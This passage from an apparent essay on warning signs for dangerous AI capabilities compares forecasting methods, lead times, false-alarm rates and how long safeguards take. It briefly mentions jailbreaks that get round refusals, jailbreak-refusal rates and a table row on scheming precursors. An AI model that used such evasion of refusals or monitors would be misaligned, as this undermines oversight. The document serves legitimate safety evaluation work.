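The virology test measures how well models troubleshoot complicated laboratory procedures. Biologists thought the risk would rise fivefold if a model matched a top team on the test, whereas superforecasters thought the risk would less than double. Both groups thought it would rise about eightfold if one in ten people without expert training succeeded in making influenza virus in the trials. Evidence that AI had helped people do the work seems to resolve much of the groups' disagreement over a test score.

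These forecasts show how seriously people would take a warning, but not when the capability will arrive or whether the virology test predicts it. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on that test, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own fields. *AI and Biological Risk* treats this score as probably enough to match a top team, but notes that test scores do not translate directly into real-world capability.

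Company statements have given less precise warnings. In April 2025, OpenAI said that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When it released GPT-5 that August, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. Anthropic said that it could no longer clearly rule out this level of risk for Claude Opus 4. The April statement is hard to score as a hit or a false alarm because later evaluations did not establish whether the models had this capability. This may be a common outcome in biology, where a decisive test would require people to attempt dangerous work.

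The essay had little direct evidence for its own forecast that AI could help experts develop new biological weapons starting in late 2026. It relied partly on extending METR's time horizon for software tasks, reasoning that models which reliably complete eight-hour tasks could probably assist advanced research. It also called such measurements very weak proxies for biological risk.

### The leads side by side

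The table below compares these records with the methods researchers have tested on benchmarks and small models. It includes leads that appear only in hindsight.

| Method | Unit of lead time | Longest lead shown | Evidence on false alarms | Tested on a dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates extrapolated over compute (OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast) | Training compute | 1,000 times | None | No |
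| Milestone success rates (Højmark and colleagues) | None tested | None | None, though estimates of full success were too low | No |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | Months | 4 to 5 | None | Yes |
| Easier cyber tasks as a ladder | Months | Up to 12 | None | Yes |
| Upper limits from failed attempts | None | None | Depends mainly on the testing budget | Yes, but not against a later onset |
| Extreme-value forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Number of queries | 100 times | Underestimated risk in 34% of cases, with no separate count of false alarms | Harmful answers from existing models |
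| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Training compute | 4.3 times | None, since every capability had arrived | No |
| Internal precursor (Howe) | Training steps | Median of 1,900 | None in 33 blocked runs, but a simpler rule failed in 10 of 10 | No |
| General ability (Ruan and colleagues) | Months | About 4 | None | No |
| Cyber time horizon | Months | None, since the trends were too slow | None | Yes |
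| Scheming precursors (Apollo Research) | None measured | None | False alarms and misses at various thresholds | Yes |

The largest number in the table is the least relevant to forecasting capabilities that models score zero on, because OpenAI's smaller models had already solved every problem in that forecast. Howe and Snell and colleagues worked with models that did score at or near the floor, but on simple skills.

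For dangerous capabilities, the examples of advance warning come from the cyber ranges, and there is no false-alarm rate for them. In hindsight, as of April 2026, completing 11 of 32 steps was a sign of later progress. To treat similar results as a warning, an evaluator would need to know how often models get a third of the way through an attack and then make no further progress for a year.

### How much warning is enough

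A lead time has to cover both the gap between tests and the time needed to put safeguards in place. The delay to GPT-6 Astra's release gives a rough idea of how long safeguards take. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release in early August because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. OpenAI released it about four weeks later, on 3 September.

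The safeguards included better training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also restricted what higher-risk accounts could ask for and gave its monitoring systems more context about those accounts. Four weeks is probably close to the minimum for this work, since OpenAI was improving safeguards it already had and a developer starting from nothing would need longer.

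OpenAI released its three models in July, early September and mid-November, so testing only at major releases would leave gaps of two months or more. If safeguards take another month, a forecaster would need at least three months' lead in the worst case, when the sign becomes detectable just after a test. On The Last Ones, the two-month lead from Claude Opus 4.6 would have been too short. Opus 4.5 gave a lead of four to five months, which would have been enough only if evaluators had acted on a model that completed a third of the attack.

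A developer can make some safety decisions without a forecast by testing a finished model and holding it back until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra before it could rule out the Critical level, and AISI published supporting evidence almost four months later. Detecting a capability before release is easier than predicting it before training, but it does not protect against harm from inside the company during testing. It also leaves little time for outside checks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's safety report on the 17th.

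Organisations defending their networks need more notice than a developer does, and a success by someone else's model may be the most dependable sign they get. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. So once a closed model can carry out an attack, defenders can expect some months before anyone can get the same ability from an open-weight model, whose developer can't enforce safeguards. AISI warns that this gap may not hold for jumps as large as those made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

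Infrequent testing also shortens leads measured in compute. Fine-tuning gave Snell and colleagues at most a 4.3-fold lead. Suppose a developer has that full lead and repeats its evaluations each time training compute has grown fourfold. If the sign becomes detectable just after one test, the developer will see it at the next, when the onset is only about 8% more compute away. If it becomes detectable one doubling after a test, slightly more than one doubling remains at the next. Testing after every doubling would leave a factor of at least 2.15.

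### The capabilities that never arrived

All these records overstate how well warnings work, because researchers mostly study capabilities that did arrive. Someone who looks back from the arrival of a capability will usually find an earlier signal. The same signal may also have appeared for many capabilities that never arrived, but few people write about those.

A study of only the capabilities that arrived cannot show how often a warning sign is a false alarm. Suppose evaluators follow 100 possible capabilities, of which 20 arrive within two years. A warning sign appears before 18 of the 20, and also appears for 24 of the 80 that do not arrive. A study of only the 20 that arrived would report that the sign appeared before 90% of them. But evaluators who acted on every warning would have been right 18 times out of 42, or 43% of the time. If the sign had appeared for only 4 of the 80, they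 would have been right 82% of the time, and the study would have reported the same 90%.

Howe's blocked runs are the only controlled comparison among these methods. Nobody can block a capability that cleanly in a frontier model, so evaluators have to rely on tasks that models keep failing.

Very fast onsets are missing from the data for a different reason. Researchers can measure a lead time only if at least one earlier model had the chance to show a warning sign on the same test. When models solve a new test on its first use, as happened with Zero Energy, there is no earlier record. A study that leaves out such cases will overestimate the average lead time. More cases are likely to be missed as models improve, because evaluators will have less time to build a hard test before some model can pass it.

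Forecasters can get some of the missing comparisons from the hardest unsolved tasks. Irregular's Elite challenges, on which GPT-6 Astra still scored zero, would be good candidates, as long as forecasters publish their warnings and deadlines before any model solves one.
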